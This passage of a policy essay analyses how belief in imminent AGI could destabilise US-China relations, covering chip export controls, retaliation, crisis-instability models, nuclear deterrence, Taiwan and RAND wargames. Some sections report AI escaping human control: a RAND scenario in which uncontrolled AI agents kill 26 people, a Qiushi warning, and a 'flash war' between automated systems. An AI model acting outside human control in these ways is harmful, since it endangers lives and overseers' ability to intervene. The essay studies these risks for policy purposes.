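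Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case. It expects transformative AI by 2028 and says the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acts before the opportunity passes. The paper doesn't claim the strongest form of decisiveness, because it denies that the contest has a finish line, but it does expect an advantage in computing power to grow into a durable lead in AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would gain commercially from the policy.

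Export controls meant to secure the largest possible lead are hard to limit, because the government has to worry about anything that improves Chinese AI. If it only wanted to keep chips out of missiles, it could, at least in principle, treat a chip in a hospital as harmless. Anthropic wants tighter limits on smuggling, foreign data centers, chipmaking machines and access to American models. Researchers quoted in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) also recommend restricting chipmaking equipment, because chip controls limit what China can buy today but not what it can make later.

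Technical progress adds to the pressure. Amodei guessed that better methods were reducing the computing needed for a given result about fourfold each year. At that rate, 100,000 chips next year can do what 400,000 can do now. To hold China below a fixed level of AI, the United States would have to cut China's chip supply by three-quarters every year. Amodei answers that American companies get the same improvements and use them to build better models. That protects the American lead, but China's AI still improves.

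Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, thinks Washington should pay less attention to its lead over China in AI and more to specific dangers. A Chinese system that can carry out a cyber campaign by itself is dangerous whether or not an American system is better. Tying controls to such dangers would let officials say what a control is for and when it has done enough. Remler considers Chinese AI a serious threat and does not argue for weaker controls.

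### Have the controls slowed China?

Export controls have clearly restricted China's supply of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In a broader comparison, Bresnick puts the output of Huawei's newest chips below 1 percent of what its American competitors produce. Chinese manufacturers still cannot buy the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* says this should keep them from making the most advanced generations of chips. Executives at Chinese AI companies also complain of shortages, and they have less reason to exaggerate than American advocates of the controls.

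The effect on Chinese AI models is less clear. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best American systems were at least several months ahead, which is a small gap for such a large difference in computing power. Smuggling and rented chips are part of the reason the gap is small. American prosecutors charged three people, including a founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Chinese engineers have also found ways to get more out of limited computing power. The small gap does not prove the controls are useless, because nobody has seen how China would do under controls it could not evade.

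American officials increasingly blame China's progress in AI on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale," according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials in July talks defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason for China's progress,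 while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

The accusations show how pressure moves to new targets. The United States restricted chips, so Chinese companies rented them abroad and learned from American models, and Washington then targeted both practices. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), an account of Beijing's protest, reports that by October Washington had ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and had sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. The ban on government use denies China customers rather than computing power. A Chinese official could fairly wonder what success by a Chinese AI company Washington would accept as legitimate.

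### Why controls might escalate

When the United States tries to stay as far ahead as possible, Chinese leaders have a reason to think it will use AGI to dominate China. American officials may want the lead only for defense, but they cannot prove it, for the same reasons that a country's promises about AGI are weak.

China's public statements fit this reading. Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesman calling the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction." In *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026), the commerce ministry threatens to act to defend China's "sovereignty, security and development interests." Remler notes that the Communist Party treats these as its nonnegotiable core interests. But Chinese officials use such phrases in many trade disputes, and the ministry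 also asked for talks. The statements show that Beijing resents the controls, but they are poor evidence that it expects AGI soon or would fight over chips.

In the simplified model of preventive war, a government that saw a 50 percent chance of its rival's gain expected to lose 2.0 by waiting, and would attack only if the expected loss exceeded 3.5. If tighter controls raise that chance to 80 percent and increase the size of the fall in China's share of the future from 0.4 to 0.45, the expected loss becomes 3.6, and Chinese leaders attack. Once nuclear weapons are included, war would do far too much damage for them to choose it, but the gain from a cyberattack that could prevent a fifth of the shift rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Controls are therefore more likely to lead to sabotage and theft than to war.

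According to Burdette and Demelash, a rival's hope of catching up would ease the pressure on it to attack. Export controls meant to secure a lasting lead are also meant to remove that hope.

### China's retaliation

China has retaliated economically, most clearly soon after American measures. On December 2, 2024, the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China and added 140 entities to its export blacklist. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of three materials used by chipmakers and arms manufacturers: gallium, germanium and antimony.

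Rare earths gave China more leverage. China refines more than 90 percent of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). On April 4, 2025, China began requiring export licenses for seven of these elements, including two used in magnets for cars and missiles. It was responding mainly to President Trump's new tariffs, not to chip controls. The effects came within weeks. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week, and Suzuki paused production of a car in Japan. In July, the United States lifted new restrictions on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports to American firms.

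The second round was more closely connected to chips. On September 29, 2025, Washington extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which covered thousands of affiliates at once. On October 9, China announced controls on five more rare earths and on products made abroad with Chinese material, much as the United States had long claimed control over foreign-made chips. The Chinese rules also called for individual review of exports for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. He and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30, and both sides suspended their newest measures for a year. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the American rule until November 9, 2026.

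China has since extended its suspension to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licensing requirements remain in force. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports an extension to January 27, 2027, for gallium and the other materials.

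This history supports the claim that controls invite retaliation, but the retaliation led to bargaining. Bresnick complains that China's rare-earth restrictions frightened Washington into a détente that gave away long-term advantages. For avoiding war, however, it is encouraging that China could make the United States back down by withholding magnets, because a country without such leverage would have had fewer peaceful options.

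### The comparison with Japan in 1941

Critics of economic pressure often cite the American oil embargo on Japan. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. By August Japan could no longer buy American oil, which had supplied about four-fifths of its needs. Its navy had enough oil for roughly two years, or less in a major war. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and invaded Southeast Asia, partly to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

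The oil embargo on Japan resembles the chip controls in some worrying ways. Japan depended on its rival for something that its leaders thought essential to national power, and they expected their position to get worse. The embargo may also have gone further than Roosevelt intended. Historians such as Jonathan Utley argue that he expected some oil to keep flowing, but that officials below him would not release the money to pay for it. The US government is similarly divided over chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule, even though the Commerce Department runs the controls, and Trump remarked that one adviser wanted to be friendly with China and another wanted a "blowup."

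The differences are larger, though. Japan was already fighting a huge war in China, and its ships and aircraft burned oil every day, whereas chips last for years and China keeps making and buying more. Japan could also hope to capture oil fields, but an invasion of Taiwan would probably stop its chip factories from working. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, which neither side had in 1941.

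China has turned away some American chips. After the United States approved the H20, Chinese officials raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip. In June 2026 Bresnick wrote that Beijing had not yet approved imports of the H200 and had told data center operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. This differs from Japan's situation in 1941, when its leaders would hardly have refused American oil.

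Whether chips resemble oil depends partly on how much leaders care about relative power. Suppose the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and doubles its stock every year while China's grows by 50 percent. After three years China's computing power has more than tripled, but the American advantage has grown from 10 to 1 to about 24 to 1. Someone who thinks of AI as a useful technology sees China getting richer more slowly than it might, while someone who believes that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate everyone else sees China running out of time, much as Japan was.

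The chip controls are worse than the oil embargo in that they give China less room to negotiate than Japan had. Japan's leaders knew they might get the oil back by withdrawing their troops from China and Indochina, as the United States wanted, although they found those terms intolerable. If the purpose of the chip controls is to keep the United States ahead until AGI arrives, the only concession China can offer is to fall behind.

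### The case for controls

The controls don't kill people or destroy anything, and unlike a missile strike, they can be reversed. The United States reversed several of them in 2025 and 2026. This makes mistakes less harmful. If American intelligence wrongly decides that China is months from AGI, officials who have blocked a shipment can release it later.

The ability to reverse export controls matters less if AGI really is near. Suppose controls set China back a year and AGI arrives in two. Lifting them afterwards would not recover the lost year, so Chinese leaders who expected this timeline would take little comfort in Washington's ability to change the rules. Leaders who expect AGI in 2050 would see the same delay as an annoyance.

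Controls might also serve as an alternative to force. American officials who think that controls are keeping China behind feel less of the fear of decline that Copeland blames for major wars, and have less reason to consider sabotage or air strikes. If Congress abolished the controls and Chinese companies then pulled ahead, officials who believed in AGI might turn to those more dangerous options. An assessment of the risk should therefore include the fear that controls relieve in Washington as well as the fear they create in Beijing. But if controls failed after Washington had relied on them for its security, officials might move on to sabotage, because they would already have accepted that China must not catch up.

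Anthropic also argues that an American lead of a year or two would allow more care over safety. If American and Chinese companies are nearly level, they will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. This is plausible, but American AI companies also race each other, and a lead over China would not stop that by itself. The lead would improve safety only if companies agreed to use some of the extra time to be more careful, or a government made them. In June 2026 Amodei listed chip controls among policies that keep options open but "are not enough."

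Anthropic also thinks that talks with China about AI safety will go best while the United States is far ahead. But China might refuse to discuss limits that would keep it behind. Recent events slightly support Anthropic's view, since the new controls in the November 2026 rule at least did not stop the two countries from talking. Three days after the rule, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and on keeping the trade truce, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

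Neither country has used force over the controls in the four years since the first ones, which is real evidence that controls are much safer than a strike. But during that time China could still rent chips, smuggle them, make some of its own and put pressure on American industry, and its leaders showed little sign of thinking that AGI was about to settle the world order. The greatest danger would come from a sudden, nearly complete cutoff at a time when they did think so. The United States would also be most tempted to impose one then, because officials who expected AGI within months would want to stop every remaining shipment.

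## How could belief in AGI destabilize a crisis between the United States and China?

A chip cutoff or an act of sabotage would be most dangerous in the middle of a crisis, when leaders have poor information and little time to check it. Strategists call a situation in which each side would gain by striking first "crisis instability", because fear of an attack can then be enough to start a war. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this in 1960 with a man who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

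Suppose that attacking first would cost a country 60 and that suffering the first attack would cost it 100. If a quiet end to the crisis costs nothing, attacking looks better only when leaders think the other side is more than 60 percent likely to attack. But leaders who expect a rival to dominate the world through AGI do not think that a quiet end costs nothing. Let L be the loss they expect even if nobody attacks, and r the chance that the other side will attack. Attacking first then looks better when

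100r + (1 − r)L > 60.

| Loss expected even if the crisis ends quietly (L) | Attack if r exceeds, when attacking first costs 60 | Attack if r exceeds, when attacking first costs 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 45% |
| 30 | 43% | 21% |
| 50 | 20% | Attack at any r |

The numbers are invented. The right-hand column applies to leaders who also think AI has made a first strike more effective. Each government knows that the other may be making the same calculation, which also raises r.

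### One crisis, step by step

On April 1, 2001, an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days while diplomats negotiated the wording of a letter of regret. Both governments were angry, but neither thought a week's delay would change which country was stronger. In the hypothetical crisis below, both governments expect AGI soon and think it will decide which country dominates.

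In one hypothetical crisis, Chinese intelligence hears that an American company has an unreleased model that does nearly all of the company's research. The evidence is one engineer's private message and a jump in electricity use at a data center. If China's leaders thought of AI as an ordinary industry, they would leave the report to trade officials. Because they believe AGI is imminent, they send it to the military leadership, since it may mean that China has only months left to resist American demands.

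A rumor of an American AGI breakthrough would be hard to check. An American denial would not help, since a government with a secret breakthrough would also deny it. CNAS divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. But these phases might be hard to tell apart if nobody can see AGI arrive.

Two weeks later, the cooling fails at the same data center and ruins thousands of chips. Investigators find foreign software in the control system but cannot tell who put it there or whether it caused the failure. Suppose American officials think such evidence is twice as likely after Chinese sabotage as after an accident. If they normally assume that 5 percent of serious failures are Chinese sabotage, they will now put the chance at about 10 percent. But belief in AGI gives China a motive, and if officials think China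 is desperate to stop American AGI, they might start from 30 percent and end up at 46 percent on the same evidence.

Such incidents may become more common. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects AGI to help individuals and small groups, including some with unclear links to governments, carry out attacks that once required a state. He considers this a bigger threat than a war between great powers. He also thinks cyberattacks slightly discourage war, because a commander who cannot tell whether an enemy has broken into his networks is less confident that his own attack will work. That is reassuring only if both sides are about equally unsure.

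The United States then sends a second aircraft carrier toward Taiwan to discourage China from taking advantage of the confusion. China enlarges a planned exercise near the island and readies its missiles. The two countries went through similar standoffs in 1996 and 2022 without fighting. This time, American officials suspect that the exercise is cover for cutting off the supply of chips made in Taiwan, and Chinese officials suspect that the carrier is there to protect the final stage of the AGI project. American bases and ships in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, so either side would gain something by shooting first. Delaney notes that once fighting over Taiwan starts, attacks on AI facilities in the United States will seem less outlandish.

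Suppose Chinese analysts report that an American company will finish training its next model in six weeks. In most crises, diplomats try to keep both sides talking until tempers cool. But if American officials believe the model will be AGI, they have a reason to talk for six weeks and concede nothing. Chinese officials would know this and treat every American offer of talks as a trick. Kennedy's advisers also faced a deadline in October 1962, because the Soviet missiles in Cuba would soon be ready to fire. Several of them urged air strikes for that reason, but Kennedy chose a blockade.

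A Chinese leader would have good reason to doubt the six-week deadline. Fearon points out that a brilliant idea for a weapon is useless until people have built factories, settled thousands of small decisions and trained soldiers to use it. The United States would therefore not have new weapons a week after finishing the model. The deadline is frightening only if the model could do serious damage at once, for example by breaking into the systems that control China's nuclear weapons.

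### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Neither country can safely attack the other if the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. This second-strike capability depends on hiding or protecting enough of those weapons. The United States keeps many of its warheads on submarines. China has silos, a smaller submarine fleet, and missiles that trucks can move along roads and through tunnels.

Submarines survive because they are hard to find. Light and radio waves barely penetrate seawater, and the sound of a quiet submarine fades into the background noise. Some analysts fear that AI could detect faint traces of submarines by combining data from sonar, satellites and undersea drones, and could track mobile launchers in a similar way. Others fear that AI could perfect missile defense by telling real warheads from decoys and guiding interceptors to the real ones. An attacker would benefit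 from having both capabilities, since its missile defense would only have to stop whatever its first strike missed.

To prevent retaliation, though, a first strike and missile defense would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a country has 600 warheads, roughly as many as China. A first strike that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave 30. If a missile defense then had a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, there would still be a 96 percent chance that at least one got through. If the strike and the defense both worked 99 percent of the time, the chance would fall to about 6 percent, but the attacker would have to rely on that success rate without ever having tried such an attack.

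Fearon argues that no AI could make an attacker confident that a disarming strike would succeed. The attacker would have to destroy several submarines at once, along with mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads, and thousands of machines and people would have to perform as planned. Nobody can rehearse this against a real enemy. A simulation would depend on assumptions that nobody could check, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate the probability of success.

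The defender also has many ways to make the attacker's problem harder, some of them cheap. Decoys multiply the targets. A commander can choose between plans by flipping coins in private, so that an AI can't predict the choice. Engineers can separate control systems more thoroughly from outside networks. If AI made the oceans transparent, countries could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea that Fearon credits to his colleague Andrew Lim.

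Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defense. A country could also smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon seems to doubt that AGI could stop all such smuggling.

Fearon also cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be too hard for any computer, even a quantum one. Geist's claim is weaker than the rest of the argument, because a problem that is intractable in general can still be manageable in the case an attacker faces. The points about testing, decoys and other routes don't depend on his claim.

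Fearon concentrates on what a superintelligence could not do, because he doubts that anyone can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues make the more basic objection that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. Fearon grants that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's officers or leaders. But the possibility that a superintelligence could find some way to disarm an enemy is a poor reason to order a nuclear strike, though a much better reason to fear one.

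### Why the fear is dangerous even if Fearon is right

In 1983, Soviet leaders feared that new American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could destroy their command posts in Moscow within minutes, though American officials said the missiles could not reach Moscow. That November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet commanders readied nuclear-armed aircraft in East Germany for fear of an attack that NATO was not planning. Historians still argue about how close this came to war.

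A country that doubts its second-strike capability can act quickly to restore it. It can send submarines to sea, scatter its mobile launchers, plan to fire as soon as radar shows an attack, or let junior officers fire if they lose contact with the capital. It can also automate part of the decision to fire. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind.

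These measures make retaliation more certain but accidental war more likely. China has traditionally stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles. If it mounted the warheads during a crisis to protect itself from a surprise attack, American analysts looking at satellite images could easily conclude that China was preparing to attack. Carrying out Hu Xijin's proposal to fire conventionally armed intercontinental missiles at the United States would add to the confusion.

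Fearon accepts much of this. He doubts that leaders would plan a nuclear first strike merely because AI had improved its chances of success, and worries more about each side's fear of the other in an intense crisis. He compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has a tiny economy, but it can outbid the United States over the survival of the North Korean regime because it cares more about the outcome.

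If leaders in Washington and Beijing both thought that the winner of a Taiwan crisis would also win the race to AGI, and that AGI would bring total dominance, they would each accept a greater risk of nuclear war than they would for Taiwan alone. Even if Fearon is right that AGI cannot deliver such dominance, leaders who believed it could would still accept that risk.

### A long wait or a fast race

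Mistaken fears have more time to cause trouble if AGI takes decades to arrive. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, assumed in her 2025 collection with colleagues that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away and that powerful but ambiguous systems would come sooner. She compares this interim period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and limits and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

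Kreps thinks the danger would pass sooner if AI developed quickly and other governments could follow its progress through test results and the use of computing power. AGI might even calm crises once it arrived. A leader could ask it how a blockade would affect the other side's domestic politics, or how a rival would interpret a military exercise. Two governments whose systems gave similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

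Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it makes companies careless. He writes that in 2023 they sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically got a few days or weeks to test a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state in their policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do. Brundage expects armed forces to feel the same pressure and hand more decisions to AI. This could lead to a "flash war," in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other and do great harm before any human can intervene. Governments had years during the Cold War to develop hotlines and habits of restraint, but AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

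If Kreps is right, scares should follow rumors and secrecy, and ease once governments can see what a new system does. Brundage's view implies that scares should become more frequent as AI improves faster, even when companies publish a lot about their models, and that some should begin with an accident or a theft. The American alarm at DeepSeek in January 2025 fits both accounts. Most officials had not followed DeepSeek's work beforehand, and the speed of China's progress frightened them even though the company had released its model for anyone to examine.

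By late 2026 Kreps's window of 15 to 30 years looks too long. That weakens her forecast of a long wait but not her point about uncertainty, since a short period can be uncertain too. Her remedy depends on openness, and she admits that a government could put itself at a disadvantage by disclosing its progress when its rival does not. A government that thinks it is racing for dominance will probably prefer secrecy, so the most likely result is fast progress that rivals cannot see, which both writers have reason to fear. Better forecasts might not calm anyone either, since in the simplified model of preventive war, proof that a rival would succeed could lead a waiting government to attack.

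### Taiwan's chips

American companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading AI chips, but the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them, largely in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force.

Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chances that a crisis over Taiwan turns into war. Others think Taiwan's chip factories protect it, a view that Craig Addison's 2001 book *Silicon Shield* made popular. They argue that China would not risk wrecking an industry it depends on, and that the United States would fight to keep that industry out of Chinese hands.

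China has become less dependent on Taiwan's chip factories. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), given to a House committee, states that Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent of the market before 2023. American export controls encouraged this change and keep the best Taiwanese-made chips out of China. A war that destroyed the factories would therefore harm American AI more than Chinese AI, which greatly weakens the protection the factories give Taiwan.

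How much this tempts Chinese leaders should depend on when they expect AGI. In the hypothetical case used for the comparison with Japan's oil, the United States has ten times as much computing power as China and doubles it every year, while China's grows by 50 percent a year. If a war stopped all new American chips but left China's growth intact, the United States would keep the chips it already had, and China would need almost six years to catch up.

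| Years until AGI | American advantage without a war | American advantage if the war stops new American chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 24 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 5 | 42 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |

If AGI is a year away, destroying Taiwan's chip factories achieves little, because the United States already has the chips it needs. Leaders who expect AGI in perhaps three to six years would be most tempted to destroy them, so a belief that AGI is only months away should reduce the temptation. Frightened leaders might not realize this, or might blockade Taiwan to gain something to bargain with. The example also overstates China's position, because its chipmakers use foreign machines and materials that they could not easily buy during a war.

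Belief in AGI gives American leaders a stronger reason to defend Taiwan. That helps deter an attack if Beijing knows about it. But if Chinese leaders see Taiwan as a question of nationhood and AI as one industry among many, they may badly underestimate how hard the United States would fight.

### What Beijing believes

For years, most evidence suggested that the Chinese government wanted useful AI and gave little thought to AGI. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes an account of China's annual political meetings in which some delegates cheered for an AGI "moonshot" in 2023, but a year later most saw AGI as a distant goal. Chan testified in April 2026 that AGI is still not the goal of Chinese policymakers. They want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care and government, although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI.

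Chinese companies concentrate on cheap, practical models partly because some cannot afford the largest ones or get the chips for them. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. The Chinese companies' priorities could change if they had more chips.

Many Chinese experts also disagree with Silicon Valley about how AGI will come. American Affairs describes a school of thought in which AGI will emerge from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world, not from ever larger language models. According to the magazine, a more influential view is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity.

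The Jamestown Foundation (2025), by contrast, argues that the Party-state now sees general intelligence as both attainable and necessary, and that Beijing has combined the pursuit of AGI with the spread of ordinary AI in a single project. This disagreement is hard to settle by watching what China builds, because AGI and ordinary AI both require chips and data centers. In the CNAS report, Stokes examines Chinese aims through four "lenses" and concludes that China's approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. He thinks AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI researchers as it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so.

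Evidence from 2026 shows more Chinese interest in the most powerful AI but no agreement about it. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang et al., 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, treats superintelligence as a serious subject. But the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued in a Chinese policy journal that huge spending on AI had done little for productivity outside the technology industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

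*Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Beijing wants to bring AI into 90 percent of the economy by 2030 and worries most that AI could threaten the Party's rule. According to VandeHei, both governments think that the country with the most powerful AI will win the economic and military competition of the coming decades. This is close to believing that AGI would be decisive, but it does not imply a belief that AGI is imminent.

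On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan, cited in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article may express only the journal's view, and it does not call for slowing down. Chinese companies have also begun to talk openly about AI that improves itself, and Zhipu wants its next model to be fully self-training. But jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies believe in AGI and not yet in superintelligence.

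*Qiushi* warned about AI escaping human control, not about an American victory. Leaders who fear losing control of AI have a reason to want limits on everyone's AI, including their own, while leaders who fear an American victory have a reason to sabotage American projects. So far there is little public sign that China's leaders expect American AGI to leave them unable to resist American demands.

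Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI researcher at Cambridge, argues in a 2026 chapter called "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that people associated with the United States invented and spread almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote the chapter and add that some of these people probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. The Wire China similarly describes the race to AGI as one between American companies, justified by fear of Chinese AGI.

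The story that China is racing to build AGI could become true if Americans act on it, because China may then feel that it has to race. American officials who believed the story would cut off chips and expand military AI. Chinese officials would respond with a crash program of their own, giving the Americans the proof they had lacked. China's drive to make its own chips after the 2022 export controls looks a little like this, but Chan notes that China had set out to lead the world in chips as early as 2014, well before Washington worried about AGI. The story is also closer to the truth now that Chinese companies are openly pursuing AI that improves itself.

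### Who believes, and who thinks the other side does

If neither government expects AGI to be decisive, the hypothetical crisis remains mostly a dispute over Taiwan. Nobody in Beijing acts on the engineer's message, and the cooling failure is handled as an insurance claim. Automated weapons could still escalate the crisis, because the flash war Brundage describes doesn't depend on beliefs about AGI.

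If Chinese leaders believed AGI was imminent but American leaders did not, American officials might let a company announce a self-improving model during a standoff over Taiwan without realizing how Chinese leaders would interpret the news. They would also take few precautions against an attack whose motive they did not understand. Chinese leaders would probably not realize that the Americans were indifferent, because President Trump keeps saying that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

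The public evidence from late 2026 better fits a third case, in which many American officials believe AGI is imminent and most Chinese leaders do not. The Americans will tend to interpret an accident as sabotage and an industrial policy as a race for dominance. Chinese leaders will suspect that AGI is an excuse for holding China back, so they may not offer the reassurance that would help, even though they notice the Americans' fear. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview on a Chinese news site, describes American alarm over Chinese models as close to panic. In this case, the United States is the more likely attacker if a Chinese model suddenly seems to have pulled ahead.

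Delaney thinks that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, and that an American success could therefore surprise them. If that happened during a standoff, Chinese leaders would start to fear American AGI when their missiles were already on alert.

Both governments would then believe that AGI is imminent, which is the most dangerous case once a crisis has started. If each expects to lose 50 even if the crisis ends quietly, each will attack if it thinks the other is more than 20 percent likely to, and each knows that the other has the same threshold. But both also have the most reason in this case to prepare in advance. They could, for example, use the channel for AI incidents that they agreed on in September, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

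## What do exercises and formal models show about belief and escalation?

No government has faced a crisis in which it thought AGI was months away. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in exercises, where officials and analysts act out such a crisis, and in mathematical models of how two rational governments would behave.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises put 10 to 16 people on a mock Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the American president on national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and leads a two-hour meeting that participants don't need to prepare for. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise looks like the present. An expert briefs the committee, which discusses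 its options and recommends one to the president. Then the situation changes, usually for the worse, and the committee meets again.

### Two Moonshots

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, summarize six runs of an exercise about a race with China. At the committee's first meeting, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to pursue a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. At the second, the committee hears that a leading American AI company has passed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and that the company wants direct government support.

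Participants had to judge whether China's 12-month schedule was realistic and whether the company was right about its own system, but they could not check either technical claim. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Much of the discussion was about industrial policy. Participants often favored capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some of their ideas involved giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

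According to Predd and colleagues, participants' views of the first-mover advantage influenced how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but could undermine stability in a crisis with China. Participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and wanted it so quickly that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.

Participants who stressed safety risks recommended seeking an entente with China for the sake of long-term human security, even if this meant giving up some of America's advantage. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's.

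This result is consistent with the warning about belief, but "more aggressive" can mean many things, and seriously considering a risky option is much less drastic than ordering a strike. The wish to bypass procedures may be more worrying. When American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in 1964, Robert Johnson had time to point out that they might not know where all of it was. A committee that thinks it has only weeks might not hear such an objection.

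Everyone in the exercise heard about the same 12-month deadline, so the exercise is better evidence about decisiveness than about imminence. Participants still disagreed about how much time they had to act, partly because they defined AGI differently. Someone who takes AGI to mean a system that matches people at most office work could think the decisive moment had already come. The company's announcement could look like just one more step to someone who expects AGI to outclass everyone at everything.

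The $200 billion figure is also less than a third of what the largest American technology companies are spending on data centers in 2026, so the same report might alarm a committee less in late 2026. But that committee would find the 12-month schedule much easier to believe.

### Blaming the wrong attacker

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency exercise four times beginning in spring 2025. The exercise starts with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. The simulated attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the committee does not know who is responsible.

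Participants said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war, and thought it would call for an assertive response to preempt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Participants would want China in an international coalition if terrorists were responsible, and would need its help at once to lock down networks if a rogue AI was. They recognized that the United States could hardly mobilize against China around Taiwan while working closely with it to contain an AI.

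A week later in the scenario, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. Any committee that had mobilized against China would now need help from the country it had been threatening.

Participants in all four runs also worried about further attacks, and said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them toward stronger responses and preventive action. This is weak evidence against the hope that leaders will be cautious about a danger they don't understand. But participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as hardening military communications and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised.

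Smith and colleagues did not compare people who believed in AGI with people who did not, so their exercise cannot show whether believers blame China more readily. The argument that they do still depends on calculations like the one in the hypothetical data center crisis.

### A game with rival teams

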